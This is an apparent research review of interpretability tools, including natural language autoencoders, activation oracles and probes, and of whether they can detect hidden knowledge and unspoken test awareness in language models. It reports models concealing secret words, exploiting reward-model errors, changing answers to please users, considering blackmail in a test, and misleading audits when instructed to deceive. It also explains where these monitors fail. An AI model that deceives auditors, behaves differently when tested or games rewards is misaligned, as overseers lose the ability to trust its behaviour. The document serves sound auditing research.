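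An activation oracle improved on these white-box results. *Activation Oracles* reports that it scored 21% on the secret word, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method, and 59% on the hidden instruction, compared with 52%. The secret-word comparison is rough because the oracle was tested on 20 words and the earlier method on three. Prefilling still did far better than the oracle on the hidden instruction.

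### How an NLA learns to describe activations

A tester has to know what to ask an oracle, whereas an NLA describes an activation without a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both models in the pair as copies of the target model. The verbaliser $V$ receives an activation $h$ in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and the reconstructor $R$ works from the verbaliser's text. Together they should minimise

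$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(V(h))\|^2$$

Training has two stages:

1. **Warm start.** An untrained copy writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the last word. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. At this point the NLA typically explains 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.
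2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbaliser writes new texts and earns a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. A penalty discourages it from drifting away from readable language. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new texts at the same time. The finished NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance.

The NLA's reward does not require its text to be true, but a tester can check whether the text describes something that affects the model. The tester edits the text $z$ to make $z'$ and steers the model with the difference, $R(z') - R(z)$. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's texts did. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in these texts and steering with the difference made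 odd answers much more common. The behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, so the experiment is more a demonstration of the method than a finding about Opus.

### What the three tools cost

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 H100-hours. The NLA then writes about 500 tokens for every activation. The table prices this at $2.74 an hour and, for the last column, assumes that a server with one H100 generates 1,000 tokens a second and that an oracle's answer has 30 tokens:

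| Tool | Training | Cost per million activations |
|---|---|---|
| **SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 27B** | 272 H100-hours, $750 | Under 1 cent |
| **Activation oracle for Gemma 2 9B** | 12 H100-hours, $33 | $23 |
| **NLA for one layer of Gemma 3 27B** | 576 H100-hours, $1,580 | $380 |

The NLA figure leaves out the warm start and Claude's summaries. The oracle is for a smaller model, but even the oracle for Llama 3.3 70B took only 90 hours on H200s, which are more powerful chips.

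The difference in cost is larger in use. Running an SAE over a million conversations of 2,000 tokens costs about $4, whereas running an NLA would cost about $760,000. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. At that length, the NLA would already produce 5 million tokens of text. Using an NLA to read 50 activations from a single odd transcript costs only about 2 cents, so NLAs suit individual cases better than monitoring.

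The ministry does not need to train an NLA if it uses one of the released ones, which may also work on fine-tuned versions of the same model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues gave NLAs the difference in activations between models trained to keep a word secret and the original models. The texts the NLAs produced revealed the word for most of the models. This method requires access to the original model as well as the fine-tuned one.

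### Does the model know that it is being tested?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 by generating an NLA text for each of 50 random tokens from the replies in each transcript. They counted a transcript as aware if a grader model found a sign of test awareness in any of the 50 texts. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the rate as 26% for a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% for ordinary conversations with Claude.

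Since one text in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, small error rates matter. If one text in 1,000 wrongly suggests a test, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{50} \approx 0.05$$

The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that such errors are rarer than this, but they could be more common in transcripts that look like tests. The verbaliser is a copy of Opus, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer more than the activation contains. It might recognise a benchmark from a few clues even if the target model had not.

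Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect them. Steering Opus towards test awareness raised the NLA measure on all six evaluations, and steering away from it lowered the measure. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise. This is reasonable evidence that the measure tracks something related to test awareness, but, as the researchers point out, it doesn't show that a score of 20% means the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

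The measure did badly in a test of whether Opus would blackmail an engineer. The model wrote about its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. A sample of fifty random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a long reply, but the NLA's texts for tokens right next to such remarks didn't mention the suspicion either.

Probes have the same difficulty with beliefs that nobody can observe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes distinguished evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC above 0.7 in every model tested, while at least 93.9% of the models' replies did not mention any awareness of being evaluated. But the prompts also differ in style and subject, and the probes may have detected those differences instead.

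In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) wanted to know, for each prompt, whether the model believed it was being evaluated. To try to establish this, they trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its reply whenever it held that belief, without writing about it in its reasoning. They then tested ten linear probes, 22 measures from the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, using only activations from before the sign appeared. None reliably predicted the sign.

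That result is discouraging, but the sign may not mean quite what the researchers intended. It appeared in 99.7% of replies to a multiple-choice knowledge test and only 5.0% of replies to a set of harmful requests, so it seems to depend on whether a prompt looks like an exam question. The tools had also been built on the original Qwen model, and the extra training may have changed the activations enough to make the tools less accurate. The researchers did not test NLAs.

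### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave an NLA to an AI auditor investigating the 2025 auditing game's model, which exploits invented errors in reward models. The auditor won if it showed that the model knew about these errors as a documented phenomenon. Without access to the training data, it won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, according to Anthropic. SAEs did not reliably help. Their latents revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the common cause of those habits.

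The comparison between the SAE and the NLA may not be fair. Both had trained on general text without the documents about the invented errors, but the NLA began as copies of the misaligned model, which had already learned from those documents. Training the copies to write about activations may have led them to repeat what they had learned, whether or not the particular activation contained it. An auditor may not mind where the clue came from, but anyone who wants to know what the model was representing at a given moment should also run the verbaliser on activations from a clean model and check whether it still mentions reward models.

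The choice of layer mattered a great deal. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located the relevant information. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular habits but never mentioned reward models. A tester with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and might have to train several NLAs.

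Simpler methods might also have found the cause. When the auditor could search the pretraining data, which contained the documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. Later tests by Marks and colleagues suggest that plain text completion might have worked even without access to that data.

### Accurate reconstruction does not make the text true

NLA texts often contain invented details. For example, a text may correctly describe a passage as about Korean history but name a historical source that isn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. They judged only claims about the input, because anyone can check those. The accuracy of claims about the model's reasoning could be higher or lower.

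Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that training rewards texts that identify an activation, which is different from describing it correctly. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a version of this point. Suppose $\pi$ swaps words consistently, for instance "trade" with "espionage". Let the new verbaliser apply the swap after writing, and the new reconstructor undo it before reading:

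$$V' = \pi \circ V, \qquad R' = R \circ \pi^{-1}, \qquad R'(V'(h)) = R(V(h))$$

The two NLAs rebuild exactly the same activation, so they get the same score, but a person reading the new texts would see espionage wherever the old ones mentioned trade. The warm start and the penalty make such an extreme swap unlikely. Still, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some early runs without a warm start produced garbled text while their reconstruction scores kept rising. Denamganaï also cites an experiment that began training with deliberately false summaries. The resulting NLA rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one, although judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

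Denamganaï then tested whether NLA texts help a reader tell a true account of a conversation from similar false ones. A score of 0% means the texts help no more than texts from unrelated conversations, and 100% means the reader always ranks the true account first. A judge model scored 12% with NLA texts for Qwen 2.5 7B and about 25% with NLA texts for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 92% to 100% with the transcripts. Scores were still lower than with the transcripts when an activation oracle or the logit lens replaced the NLA.

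These accounts were about the content of the conversation, which a tester could read directly. Denamganaï therefore also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which a tester can't tell from the transcript. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA's texts never mentioned the hint. So if the ministry can name the property and obtain labels, a probe is a better and much cheaper choice than an NLA.

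### Activation oracles can answer without reading much

Oracles can also use the question to guess what kind of answer is expected, then make one up. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested the released oracle for Qwen3 32B on reasoning problems and found 49.4% of its answers too vague to be useful. Its specific answers were sometimes badly wrong. For instance, when a model was working on a problem about ice cubes, the oracle said the model was considering how many eggs some hens had laid.

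A correct answer from an oracle may also be weak evidence, because most of its training examples ask it to predict the words before or after an activation, so it can recover nearby text and paraphrase it. To rule this out, researchers in one test took activations from identical words as Qwen worked on puzzles with and without a key piece of information. In 53 of 54 pairs, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions on whether information was missing. In another test, it was barely better than chance at detecting that Qwen had changed its answer to please the user (AUC 0.55). A probe reached 0.77, but it was tested on its own training data, so that figure is probably too high.

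The oracle did better on multiple-choice questions about why Qwen was about to reconsider a step. It got 66% right, while a language model that saw only the same few words got 47%, but there were just 15 questions. The oracle also detected weak steering before the generated text changed, which may help explain why oracles do well on model organisms with narrow training.

The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends asking each question again without an activation. If the answer is just as good, the oracle is relying on its own knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes changes to training, including using text that the target model wrote and activations from several layers. These changes reduced vagueness and invented answers by a statistically significant but modest amount.

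### Ask the model afterwards

The simplest alternative is to finish the test and then ask the model whether the conversation was an evaluation. This takes almost no extra work and needs only a chat window. It can also reveal more than counting the model's unprompted remarks about being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being evaluated in 11.0% of cases, and the newer Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%. When the institute asked afterwards, however, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%.

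Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on asking the model. First, the question may prompt the model to look back over the whole conversation and connect clues that it had not connected while answering. They expect a verbaliser to do less of this because it receives only one activation. Second, the model may answer dishonestly. They suggest that an NLA might be honest even if its target model is not, because its training rewards an informative description of the activation.

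The objection about timing is convincing, because a model that calls a conversation a test afterwards may not have suspected anything during it. The concern about honesty is reasonable too, since Cywiński and colleagues' models denied knowing their secrets. But prefilling overcame most of those denials, and the ministry could use it here by starting the model's answer with "Looking back, that conversation was". White-box methods don't guarantee honesty either, since *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (2026) found that a model instructed to deceive can mislead both black-box and white-box methods.

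The ministry should ask the same question after real submissions too, since some models may call almost anything a test. If the grader gives that answer much more often for the fairness tests than for real submissions, the ministry can rewrite the tests to resemble real submissions and see whether the grades change. It can do this without knowing exactly what the model suspected while grading.
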